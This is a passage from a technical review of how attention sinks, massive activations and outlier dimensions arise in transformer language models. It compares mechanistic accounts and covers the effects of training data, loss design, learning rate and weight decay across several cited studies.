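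Real language models show similar behaviour. One head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on computer code. Zeroing its output greatly worsens predictions on code but barely affects them on Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues also followed one layer of OLMo 7B through training, using a single short prompt. Attention to the sink tokens rose quickly and settled above 90%, while their values shrank far below those of other tokens. The evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo was inconclusive.

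Mutual reinforcement does not explain massive activations. In toy models with one or two layers, sinks formed but the BOS token's residual stream stayed at a normal size. It grew unusually large only in models with three or more layers.

### An amplifier that recognizes the first token

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the computation that writes massive activations in Llama 2 7B. In this model family, the feed-forward block is

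FFN(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. In the early block that writes the massive activation, SiLU has almost no effect on the first token. The block then simply multiplies one linear function of x by another, so its output is quadratic in x. In the massive channels, it is close to

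λ (s · x)² = λ d cos²θ

Here s is a fixed direction of length 1, θ is the angle between s and x, d is the number of channels, and λ is a very large gain. RMSNorm has already set the length of x to √d, so only its direction matters. The output for a token whose cosine with s is 0.5 is 100 times as large as the output for a token whose cosine is 0.05. All the massive channels respond to nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

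The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore the same linear function of its own vector in every text, and training can adjust this function until it turns almost any token towards s. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items produce massive activations when they come first. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose embeddings hardly changed during training. Full stops and line breaks can trigger the amplifier later in a text because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads.

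*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of this isolation in five trained models, using texts without BOS and forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, from zero to 51% in Qwen2 7B and from zero to 47% in Pythia 1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. Massive activations also appeared there. Giving the first token's key a false position number hardly weakened the original sink in any of the models.

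Once the amplifier and normalization have made the first token's vector nearly constant, its keys lie along only one or two directions in each head. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a head becomes a sink head when its queries lie closer to these directions than to the keys of other tokens. The head needs enough dimensions to keep the two groups of keys apart. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, dividing the same total attention width among different numbers of heads. The sink rate was 11% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each and 46% with 32 heads of 128 dimensions each.

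However, the quadratic amplifier cannot be the general cause of either structure. When the same team replaced it with a single linear layer, or replaced all feed-forward blocks with attention, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 600 and 700, still far above normal. The sink rate rose to 59% and 74%. These networks built up the large values over several layers instead of in one step.

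GPT-2 produces its sink in another way. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and a learned constant, or bias, to the queries. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations, whose keys match the query biases. Removing the biases cut average attention to the first token from 56% to 25%. Replacing the vector for position 1 with the one for position 2 cut it to 2%. But many models with strong sinks have neither query biases nor learned position vectors. If training produces sinks through such different circuits, the circuit itself is unlikely to be the reason it does so.

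### What happens when the massive activation is removed

The strongest evidence that massive activations cause sinks comes from experiments on trained models. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to BOS in LLaMA3 8B, the BOS vector stayed at most twice as long as other tokens' vectors, and the sink rate fell from at least 85% in most layers to zero in every layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the length of the first token's vector and the attention it receives both jump at around layer 2. The paper interprets this correlation as the large vector triggering the sink.

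Both results concern the order of layers in a trained network. They show that its heads use the massive activation to find the first token, but the heads may have had a sink earlier in training, before the activation grew, and started using the activation later. Chen and Yao (2026) raise another objection in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*. Deleting a block's output changes the direction of the vector as well as its length, and after normalization the direction is nearly all that the next block receives. The deletion therefore can't show that the heads need a large activation, since they may only need one with a distinctive direction.

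### Gradients that pile up at the sink

Chen and Yao propose that the sink comes first and the massive activation is a response to it. Their argument is about backpropagation, the calculation that works backwards from the loss to find how each part of the network should change. Suppose that uₜ is the gradient arriving at a head's output at position t, and that aₜₛ is the attention that position t gives to token s. The gradient on the value vector of token s is then

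∂L/∂vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ · uₜ

A token that many later positions attend to collects gradients from all of them, weighted by attention, which makes it a gradient sink. If 1,000 later tokens each place half their attention weight on the first token, its weights add up to 500. The other half is spread over those 1,000 tokens, so the weights for each of them add up to only 0.5 on average.

The size of the total gradient depends on how closely the individual gradients align. If all 1,000 point in the same direction, the sum is 500 times as large as one of them (1,000 × 0.5). If they are independent and average out to zero, the sum is only about 16 times as large (the square root of 1,000 × 0.5²). A theorem in the paper bounds the gradient for cases in between.

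RMSNorm can then shrink this gradient. It gives the same output for x as for 100x, so if x is already 100 times larger, a change of a given size alters the output only a hundredth as much. The gradient that passes back through the normalization is a hundred times smaller too. In the example, it falls from 500 units to 5. A massive activation thus hardly affects what the next block computes in the forward direction, while it protects the first token from a huge gradient in the backward direction. (The part of the gradient that travels along the residual stream without entering the block does not shrink.)

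Chen and Yao measured gradients in Llama-type models with about 100 million and 300 million parameters, which they trained from scratch. Gradients on keys and values peaked sharply at the first token, and the peak was several times higher for values than for keys. The gradient on the first token's query was exactly zero, because that token can attend only to itself. Larger activations also had proportionally smaller gradients after normalization, although this follows almost directly from the RMSNorm formula.

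McClendon and colleagues tested the same relation by deleting large channels one at a time and measuring the gradient at the sink token. The gradient multiplied by the token's rms stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the size of the whole token matters, not just its largest channel. The test was weak, though, because deleting the largest channel changed the rms by only about 5%, while the product varied from 0.89 to 0.95 across deletions. They also point out that the theory sets only a minimum size, so it doesn't explain why a massive activation would stop growing or shrink later in training, as many do.

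The account also doesn't explain which updates would make the activation grow. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and shrinking the gradient at one token doesn't by itself do that. Chen and Yao acknowledge that they explain why massive activations can be useful once gradients pile up, but not the whole process by which a network learns them.

### The V-scale test

If massive activations are a response to piled-up gradients, then reducing those gradients in some other way should make them smaller and leave the sinks in place. Chen and Yao tested this with a small change called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

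v → v · r / (r + C), where r = ‖v‖²

V-scale leaves a value vector with r = 100C at 99% of its length but shrinks one with r = 0.01C to 1%, where C is a constant learned separately for each head. The gradients passed back to the short vector shrink to between 1% and 3% of their size. V-scale mainly affects sink tokens because their value vectors are short. It doesn't directly change the attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys.

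Models trained with V-scale kept their sinks, which were slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's residual stream and feed-forward outputs were clearly smaller than in the ordinary models at both sizes. The V-scale models also reached a slightly lower loss, so the change did not come from poor training.

This result fits the backward account and is strong evidence that sinks can exist with much weaker massive activations. It is weaker evidence that gradients are the reason, because V-scale also changes the forward computation. An ordinary network has to produce a very short value vector for the sink, and a constant, easily recognized input may help it do so. V-scale shortens small values automatically, so the network may need that constant input less. A cleaner experiment would shrink the gradients without changing the forward pass.

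### Which comes first?

The three accounts predict different orders of events during training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't specify an order, so the second row gives the simplest reading of their mechanism, in which heads learn to use a constant vector that already exists.

| Account | Order in training | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual reinforcement | Attention to the sink rises as its values shrink | Lasting sinks with large values |
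| Forward route | Massive activation, then sink | Sinks without massive activations |
| Backward route | Sink, then massive activation | Massive activations without sinks |

We can't yet tell from training records whether attention sinks or massive activations form first. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw them appear together at around step 1,000 in Pythia, but the public checkpoints near that point are from steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so one could have formed several hundred steps before the other. In OLMo 7B, Guo and colleagues found that attention to the sink levelled off early while the first token's vector kept growing steadily until the end of training, so the later growth wasn't driven by a need for more attention.

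Experiments that alter the network are more informative. Sinks form without massive activations in the shallow toy models and in larger models with differently placed normalization, so the forward route can't be the only way to form them. But removing the need for a sink tends to remove both. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a gate that could switch it off depending on the current token, the sink rate fell from 46% to 6% and the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 186. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that a similar gate kept both attention to the first token and the size of that token's vector low throughout training. These results suggest that massive activations depend on sinks more than the reverse.

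When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the loss only from position 1,024 onwards, the sink rate fell to 13%, but the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. The result seems to contradict the backward account but doesn't refute it, because nobody has measured the gradients in these models. The sink rate counts only heads above a threshold, while the gradient depends on the total attention a token receives. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a head that gives the first token 20% of its attention falls below the threshold but still contributes a total weight of about 800.

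None of the accounts predicts where in the network sinks begin. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* argues that any explanation must account for sinks spreading outwards from the middle layers in Pythia 1B and OLMoE. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that early layers combine context and late layers predict the next token, which leaves the middle layers freer to develop extreme values. This would fit well with dormant heads, but they did not test the hypothesis during training.

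### Are sinks there to prevent over-mixing?

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks benefit the network as a whole, as well as the single head with nothing to do described in the accounts so far. Each attention layer replaces some of a token's own information with an average over other tokens. Over many layers or in a long text, repeated averaging can make the vectors so similar that the network can't distinguish the tokens, a problem called over-mixing. Sinks reduce this mixing, because a head that attends to a sink adds almost no information from other tokens.

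They support this with a bound on how much a small change to one token can affect another token at the top of the network. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path between the two tokens, then adds up these products over all the paths. If sinks reduce the attention between ordinary tokens to a tenth, a path that passes through attention in three layers contributes a thousandth as much.

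Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B and tracked how far the effect spread. It spread much more widely when they removed BOS from the prompt, but this may be only because removing BOS damages a model that has learned to depend on it. In one of their small models, which was trained with BOS always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total number of tokens but with texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and became more common as the texts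 got longer, up to a point.

The larger models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained fit this prediction less well. Increasing the maximum text length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the sink rate only from 42% to 46%. They propose that sinks help heads focus on nearby words by absorbing attention that would otherwise go to distant words. This also limits mixing, but the benefit comes from predictions that need only a short context. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a network whose training loss covers only positions far into a text. Over-mixing should be worst there, so if sinks exist to limit it, they should be at least as common as usual, but the sink rate fell to 13% in that setting.

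## How do the data and the training objective shape them?

Both the training data and the training objective affect sinks, as expected if heads need sinks because they often have no useful information to add. Some changes to the data even move the sink to another token. Much of the evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who retrained their 60-million-parameter model many times, changing one thing each time. Their standard recipe gives a sink rate of 18%. They report a single number per setting, so differences of two or three percentage points could be chance.

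### The amount of text

Gu and colleagues trained each model for 20,000 steps of 1 million tokens each, but cut the amount of unique text from 5 billion tokens to as little as 50 million. The standard model trained on each text about four times, and the model with the least unique text about 400 times. Sinks disappeared as the amount of unique text shrank, and with 50 or 100 million tokens the sink rate stayed below 1%.

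Models trained repeatedly on so little text also memorize it. Gu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters and overfitting does not, but their curves can't separate the two. The models with little data began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, which is when sinks appear in the standard model. By step 1,000, the model with 50 million tokens had gone through its whole dataset 20 times. A network that reproduces memorized text may have fewer idle heads, in which case overfitting itself would explain the weak or missing sinks.

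The total number of tokens processed seems to matter much less than their variety. When Gu and colleagues varied the batch size from 0.25 million to 2 million tokens, the sink rate stayed between 16% and 18%. The model with the smallest batches processed 5 billion tokens in total, an eighth as many as the model with the largest batches. It still had far more sinks than a model that processed 20 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 50 million.

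Longer training strengthened sinks in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues. The sink rate was 46% after a run of 100 billion tokens and 63% after a run of 200 billion. The largest activation was smaller in the longer run, at 1,848 compared with 3,818. The longer run had both more text and more steps, so we can't tell which of them strengthened the sinks.

### Which token becomes the sink

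The first token of a training text is often an arbitrary word, because chunks can begin in mid-sentence. Gu and colleagues replaced it in every training text with a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. The sink rate rose from 18% to 27%, so sinks evidently don't depend on the first token's meaning.

They then randomized the first two tokens, and the sink moved. In this setup, 14% of heads had a sink on the second token and only 2% on the first. When they randomized only the second token, the sink stayed on the first, in 21% of heads. With more random tokens, sinks tended to disappear.

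In the run that randomized only the second token, the sink stayed on the first token, which was real text. This is evidence against the idea that training puts the sink on whichever token carries the least information because the network can ignore its content without loss. Gu and colleagues don't explain why randomizing both tokens moves the sink.

A constant token has a much stronger effect than a random one. Gu and colleagues put the same token at one fixed position in every training text:

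| Position of the constant token | Sink rate at position 1 | Sink rate at position 2 | Sink rate at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

This result limits the explanation that the first token becomes the sink because it can attend only to itself. A token at position three can attend to two others, and the two positions before it can't attend to it. But a token that never changes has the same embedding in every text, so the network can recognize it without any computation. A network may rely on the first token's isolation only when the data contain nothing easier to recognize.

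### Packing and the BOS token

A BOS token at the start of every text is a constant token of this kind. Whether a network gets one depends on how its developers pack the training documents. If they add BOS only between documents and then cut the text into chunks, BOS can land anywhere in a chunk, and many chunks contain none. If they put it at the front of each chunk, the same token appears in the same place throughout training.

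Sinks can form without a fixed BOS. Llama and Mistral models start every input with BOS and Pythia and Qwen models don't, but all four families have sinks. Still, the fixed-token experiment suggests that BOS can make sinks far more common. A network trained with BOS may also come to depend on it, as Barbero and colleagues' small model did.

In ordinary training, the network also uses the vector at BOS to predict the first word of the text, so that vector has to carry information about likely first words. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed this prediction from the loss so that the BOS vector could serve purely as a sink. In models they trained from scratch, sinks formed earlier and performance on other tasks improved. These models performed about as well as models with gated attention, which largely removes sinks, so the improvement doesn't mean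 that better models need sinks.

### When the first token drops out of view

Some models use window attention, in which each token can attend only to the most recent w tokens. Gu and colleagues found that positions whose window includes the first token still use it as a sink. Later positions typically have no sink, not even the oldest token in their window. That token doesn't become a sink because, unlike the first token, it could attend to other tokens when the network computed its vector.

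Small windows prevented sinks from forming anywhere. Both explanations from the over-mixing debate would predict this. If sinks help heads ignore distant words, a small window makes them unnecessary because it already excludes those words. A small window also limits how much each layer can mix, which leaves less over-mixing for sinks to prevent.

Peng and colleagues argue that a window also changes how a network identifies its sink. During training, Llama models can always attend to BOS, but in Mistral models it slides out of the window. They think this is why the sink in Mistral 7B depends on the BOS embedding, whereas Llama models form a new sink within two layers when BOS is missing. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two families differ in much more than their windows. The window models of Gu and colleagues also formed sinks on the first token, even though the standard test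 texts in that study contain no BOS. Training with a window therefore doesn't seem to prevent a network from learning to find the first position.

### Predicting every token or only the answer

In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token except the first. Gu and colleagues also tried prefix language modelling, in which the model doesn't have to predict any of the first five tokens. These prefix tokens can normally all attend to one another, so the first token no longer attends only to itself. Each text still had one sink, but it could be at any of the five tokens, and the massive activations were at the same token as the sink.

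Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained tiny models, with eight layers and about a million parameters, on artificial texts of 96 tokens. Each text contains four key-value pairs among filler symbols and ends with one of the keys, and the model has to give the matching value. The filler repeats a pattern of 24 symbols, but half of its positions are random.

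The standard version's loss covers the answer and the next token at every position, while the control's covers only the answer. Both use the same architecture, data and random seeds.

| | Loss at every position | Loss on the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the first token, mean | 31.6% | 4.9% |
| The three runs | 45.5%, 8.9%, 40.5% | 5.1%, 4.6%, 5.0% |
| Layer with the strongest sink | 63.3% | 6.7% |
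| Largest activation, averaged over layers | 74.9 | 26.2 |
| Correct answers | 32.0% | 33.3% |

The control models have practically no sink. Even a head that always spread its attention evenly would put an average of about 4.4% on the first token of a 96-token text, because early positions can attend to only a few tokens.

The softmax budget predicts this result, since a head that has to produce an output at many unpredictable positions is often idle. The difference is probably real, even with only three runs per condition. Every run with the full loss had a stronger sink than every control run, which would happen by chance one time in 20. But the size of the difference is very uncertain, because one of the three runs with the full loss barely had a sink.

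It is less clear that the missing predictions were the reason. A model that ignored the question and named any value from the text would be right 25% of the time, so at 32% and 33%, neither version had learned much retrieval. Similar scores at that level can't show that a sink is useless to a model that retrieves well. The control models also had one training target per text instead of nearly a hundred. Freshly initialized networks have no sinks, and these models may have changed too little to develop any. A better test would train both versions until they could do the task.

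Rizwan and colleagues also tried filler with fewer random positions. Attention to the first token was 9.5% when 15% of the positions were random and 43.8% when half were. This fits the idea that unpredictable text creates idle heads. However, each figure comes from one run, and the three repeated runs of the standard version cover almost the same range. Rizwan and colleagues used the comparison only to choose a setting and do not count it as a result.

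### Leaving out the early positions

Sun and colleagues tested a milder version of the same change in models with 7 billion parameters by varying which positions in a text count toward the loss. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Positions in the loss | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1–1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
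| 1–4,096 (standard) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048–4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

The sink rate hardly depends on where the loss ends, but it drops sharply when the loss starts late. A late start also reduces the number of predictions per text, but that doesn't explain the drop. The runs that end at 5,120 and 6,144 tokens have about 4,096 predictions per text, as many as the standard run, yet their sink rates are only 8.0% and 5.8%, and their perplexity is no worse.

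This fits Sun and colleagues' view that sinks serve short-context predictions, but averaging is another possible explanation. If tokens' value vectors are independent and average to zero, an idle head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens adds noise proportional to 1/√n. The noise is half as large with 4 tokens as with one, and about 45 times smaller with 2,000. A head that is needed only late in a text could therefore add little noise without a sink. But this would also make sinks rarer as training texts get longer, and Barbero and colleagues found the opposite.

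Sun and colleagues' method of measuring sinks adds some doubt. They tested on sentences sampled from a web corpus, and few sentences are close to 1,024 tokens long. For the models with a late start, the sink rate may therefore mostly describe positions where those models were never trained to predict anything.

The length of the training texts has no consistent effect across studies. Barbero and colleagues saw almost no sinks in models trained on texts of 128 tokens. But Sun and colleagues measured a sink rate of 42% when they stopped the loss at 256 tokens, and two of the three tiny models with the full loss developed strong sinks on texts of 96 tokens. The studies use different criteria for a sink and very different models, so the results may not conflict.

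In these experiments, massive activations don't always weaken when the sinks do. Restricting the loss to the answer weakened both in the tiny models, but a late start in the 7-billion-parameter models weakened the sinks while the largest activation grew. Sun and colleagues don't offer a mechanism for this growth.

### Token frequency and outlier dimensions

Research on outlier dimensions began with a different property of the data, token frequency. A few tokens are extremely common and most are rare. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT and RoBERTa, older models that learn by filling in masked words. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, channels 308 and 381. Zeroing their normalization parameters cut the model's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%.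 Removing two random channels had no effect.

The size of the activations in channels 308 and 381 at a token correlates with how common that token is in the training data, much more strongly than in random channels. For channel 381, the correlation peaks in the middle layers, where removing the channel also does the most harm. For channel 308, it is strongest in the early layers, but removing the channel does the most harm near the final layer.

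Puccetti and colleagues tested whether token frequency is a cause by training three smaller BERT models from the same initialization on differently prepared text. The first model's text had a separator token after every sentence. The second's had one only every 256 tokens, which made separators about ten times rarer. The third's kept a separator after every sentence but had rare tokens in place of about half of the occurrences of common ones.

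| Training text | Accuracy on MNLI | After removing the most damaging outlier | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.7 |
| Separator every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% | 31.8 |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% | 2.4 |

Flattening the frequencies almost removed the damage, but the third model still had two channels that counted as outliers by size. The experiment therefore shows that frequency affects how much a network relies on its outliers, but gives much less evidence about whether it affects their formation. Random replacements also degrade the text, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model may simply have less performance to lose.

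Token frequency alone doesn't explain the separator results. Making the most common special token ten times rarer more than doubled the damage from removing the main outlier. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more on that channel because it had only one harmful outlier instead of two.

They also looked at models that don't process language, and found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model. They attribute this to the models' vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But they found outliers in an image model, where removing two channels cut accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Image models read patches of pixels and have no word frequencies, so a skewed vocabulary can't be the only cause.

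Later studies also find links to frequency, but these links differ. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* connects outlier dimensions in the last layer of newer models with a tendency to predict common words. In BERT, by contrast, removing the outliers made the model predict common words more often. Frequency also seems to matter for massive activations in Llama 2 7B, since the few tokens that don't trigger them at the start of a text are mostly rare characters.

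### Does the choice of corpus matter?

None of these experiments compares two ordinary collections of text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* appears to make such a comparison, because Xu describes Pythia 1B as trained on the Pile, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE as trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus. On this description, OLMo and OLMoE share a corpus and differ in architecture, so Xu attributes the contrast between OLMo's steep rise in sinks and OLMoE's gradual one to architecture.

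AI2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) gives a different corpus for OLMo, version 1.7 of AI2's own Dolma collection. If Xu's label for OLMoE is right, OLMo and OLMoE differ in both corpus and architecture, so comparing their curves can't separate the effects of the two.

The comparison between Pythia and OLMo has the same problem. Pythia uses an older design called GPT-NeoX, while OLMo resembles Llama. Both have 16 layers, but Pythia has 8 heads in each and OLMo has 16. OLMo also trained on about ten times as many tokens. Xu concedes in one passage that corpus and architecture vary together across the three models, so the timing of the first sinks can't be attributed to either. Xu also writes there that the first sinks appear later in Pythia than in the other two models, but the tables show sinks in Pythia at 6 billion tokens and none in OLMo at 52 billion.

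The training corpus may still matter. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate in trained models is about the same on all 17 kinds of text in the Pile, from legal documents to computer code. But this comparison varies the text a model reads after training, so it doesn't measure the effect of the training corpus. Measuring that effect would require training one architecture on two corpora with the same recipe and repeating each run with several seeds.

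## What do learning rate and weight decay change?

As long as the model still trains well, more weight decay tends to produce more sink heads but smaller massive activations. A higher learning rate also produces more sink heads and, up to a point, larger massive activations.

### The training runs

Most of the evidence comes from three groups that trained models from scratch and changed one setting at a time. Gu and colleagues used their 60-million-parameter model, whose standard settings are a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1.

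Sun and colleagues worked at a much larger scale. Their standard model uses the Llama design and has 7 billion parameters, with 4,096 channels and 32 layers of 32 heads. They train it on 100 billion tokens of DCLM in batches of 2 million tokens. The learning rate rises to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of that, and weight decay is 0.1. They list 5,000 training steps, but that would cover only 10 billion tokens, so the real number is probably 50,000. They count a head as a sink head if any of the first 32 positions in a 64-token text passes the 0.3 threshold. Gu and colleagues count only the first position, so the two sets of sink rates are not strictly comparable.

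McClendon and colleagues trained models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters on 512-token texts from the Dolma collection. All three used a peak learning rate of 0.0006, a cosine schedule and a weight decay of 0.1. The smallest has 8 layers and 512 channels and was trained for 40,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The other two were trained on even less text. The group varied weight decay only in the 51-million-parameter model.

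### Learning rate

Gu and colleagues first varied the learning rate with the number of steps fixed at 20,000. They then gave runs with lower learning rates more steps, so that learning rate times steps stayed the same.

| Peak learning rate | Sink rate after 20,000 steps | Loss | Steps in proportion | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 32.2% | 3.70 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 18.2% | 3.73 | 20,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
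| 0.0002 | 11.2% | 3.78 | 40,000 | 16.8% | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 2.9% | 3.92 | 80,000 | 6.3% | 3.67 |

With the number of steps fixed, a lower learning rate delays sinks and leaves fewer of them, as expected when the weights move less at each step. Training for more steps at lower learning rates made up for only part of the difference. The run with the lowest learning rate still ended with a sink rate of 6%, even though it had the lowest loss, so poor training can't explain its weak sinks. Repeated data might partly explain them. That run went through its 5 billion tokens 16 times, while the run with the highest learning rate went through them only twice, and sinks also weakened when Gu and colleagues trained on less unique text.

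The next table shows the 7-billion-parameter runs. The standard recipe uses a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a β₂ of 0.95, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100 billion training tokens. Each of the other rows changes one setting.

| Change to the recipe | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Peak learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Peak learning rate 0.00015 | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
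| Peak learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Peak learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| β₂ of 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| β₂ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

The sink rate rises with the learning rate up to 0.0006 and falls at 0.0012, where perplexity also gets slightly worse. The largest activation also grows at first but levels off sooner.

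β₂ sets how long AdamW remembers past gradients when it computes v, the running average of their squares. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 10 steps for 0.9, 20 for 0.95 and 1,000 for 0.999. The longest memory more than halved the sink rate and the largest activation, but it also made the model worse. The run can't show whether the slow average weakens sinks directly or only by hurting training.

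### Is the sink rate a sign of healthy training?

Sun and colleagues' own table gives reasons to doubt their conclusion that the sink rate is a good indicator of how well optimization is going. They base that conclusion on the tendency of poor settings to lower the sink rate and good ones to raise it. But three runs reached the same perplexity of 10.7 with sink rates of 21%, 32% and 57%. The 57% run used a constant learning rate, which Sun and colleagues count as a favourable setting although it raised perplexity from 10.1 to 10.7.

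The small models of Gu and colleagues fit the idea even less well. Among the four runs with the same product of learning rate and steps, the lower the sink rate, the lower the loss. A low sink rate can be a symptom of poor training, as in the runs with very low learning rates and few steps, but well-trained models can have one too.

### Weight decay and sinks

Gu and colleagues tested eight values of weight decay. The second column below gives the number of steps a weight with no gradient would take to shrink to about 37% of its size. This is 1/(ηλ), where η is their peak learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

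| Weight decay λ | Steps to shrink to 37% | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.001 | 2,500,000 | 15.4% | 3.72 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 25,000 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 2,500 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 1,250 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 500 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

The run lasts only 20,000 steps, so weight decay of 0.01 or less has almost no time to take effect, and the sink rate is the same as without decay. At 0.1, there are two or three more sink heads out of 80, which could be chance. At 0.5 the effect is clear, with 33 sink heads compared with 12 without decay, and the loss rises slightly, from 3.72 to 3.80.

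At a weight decay of 5.0, the model has practically no attention sinks, but it has also failed. Its weights shrink so fast that it can't retain much of what it learns, and its perplexity is about 190, compared with 41 without decay. This run therefore doesn't show that strong decay removes sinks from a working model.

Sinks also form without weight decay in both the small and large models, so weight decay can't be their cause, though it makes them more common.

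### Weight decay and massive activations

Sun and colleagues tested only two values of weight decay, but they measured both attention sinks and outlier dimensions. Removing weight decay lowered the sink rate from 46% to 34% and more than tripled the largest activation, from 3,818 to 12,275.

The run with the largest activations had fewer sinks, even though heads in trained models use the massive activation to find the sink. Sun and colleagues point out that once a few channels dominate the first token's vector, normalization cancels most of any further growth. This explains why larger activations don't bring more sinks, but not why that run had fewer.

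One possible reason weight decay gives more sinks is that it acts partly like a higher learning rate, which also gives more sinks. Weight decay keeps weights small, and the size of an AdamW update depends little on the size of the weight, so each update changes the weights proportionally more. None of these studies tested this explanation.

The other large runs suggest that the total amount of decay matters. AdamW multiplies the weight decay coefficient λ by the learning rate at each step, so a run that is longer or keeps its learning rate high applies more total decay, even if λ stays at 0.1. The four runs below share the same peak learning rate and β₂. Their schedules give a rough estimate of how much of a weight would remain at the end of training if it received no gradient, assuming 50,000 steps per 100 billion tokens.

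| Run | Share of the weight left | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 100% | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Standard | 44% | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up | 23% | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| 200 billion tokens | 19% | 63.3% | 1,848 |

As total decay increases, sinks become more common and the largest activation shrinks. This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only four runs, and the last two differ from the standard run in more than total decay. Total decay also can't explain all the differences in sink rate. In the four runs where Gu and colleagues adjusted the number of steps to the learning rate, sink rates ranged from 6% to 23% even though total decay was about the same.

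### Outlier dimensions and quantization

For outlier dimensions, the evidence on learning rate is more direct than the evidence on weight decay. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) measures them with a version of kurtosis, a statistic for how unevenly activity is spread over the channels. It divides each channel's mean squared activation by the average over all channels, then squares these ratios and averages them. The result is 1 if all channels are equally active and 500 if only one of 500 channels is active.

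In that study, lower learning rates reduced kurtosis in several architectures. Cutting the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced it without slowing training. In a 125-million-parameter model, raising the rate from 0.0004 to 0.001 increased the average kurtosis from 46.7 to 61.4. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' results in the lower half of the range they tested, where a higher learning rate gave larger massive activations.

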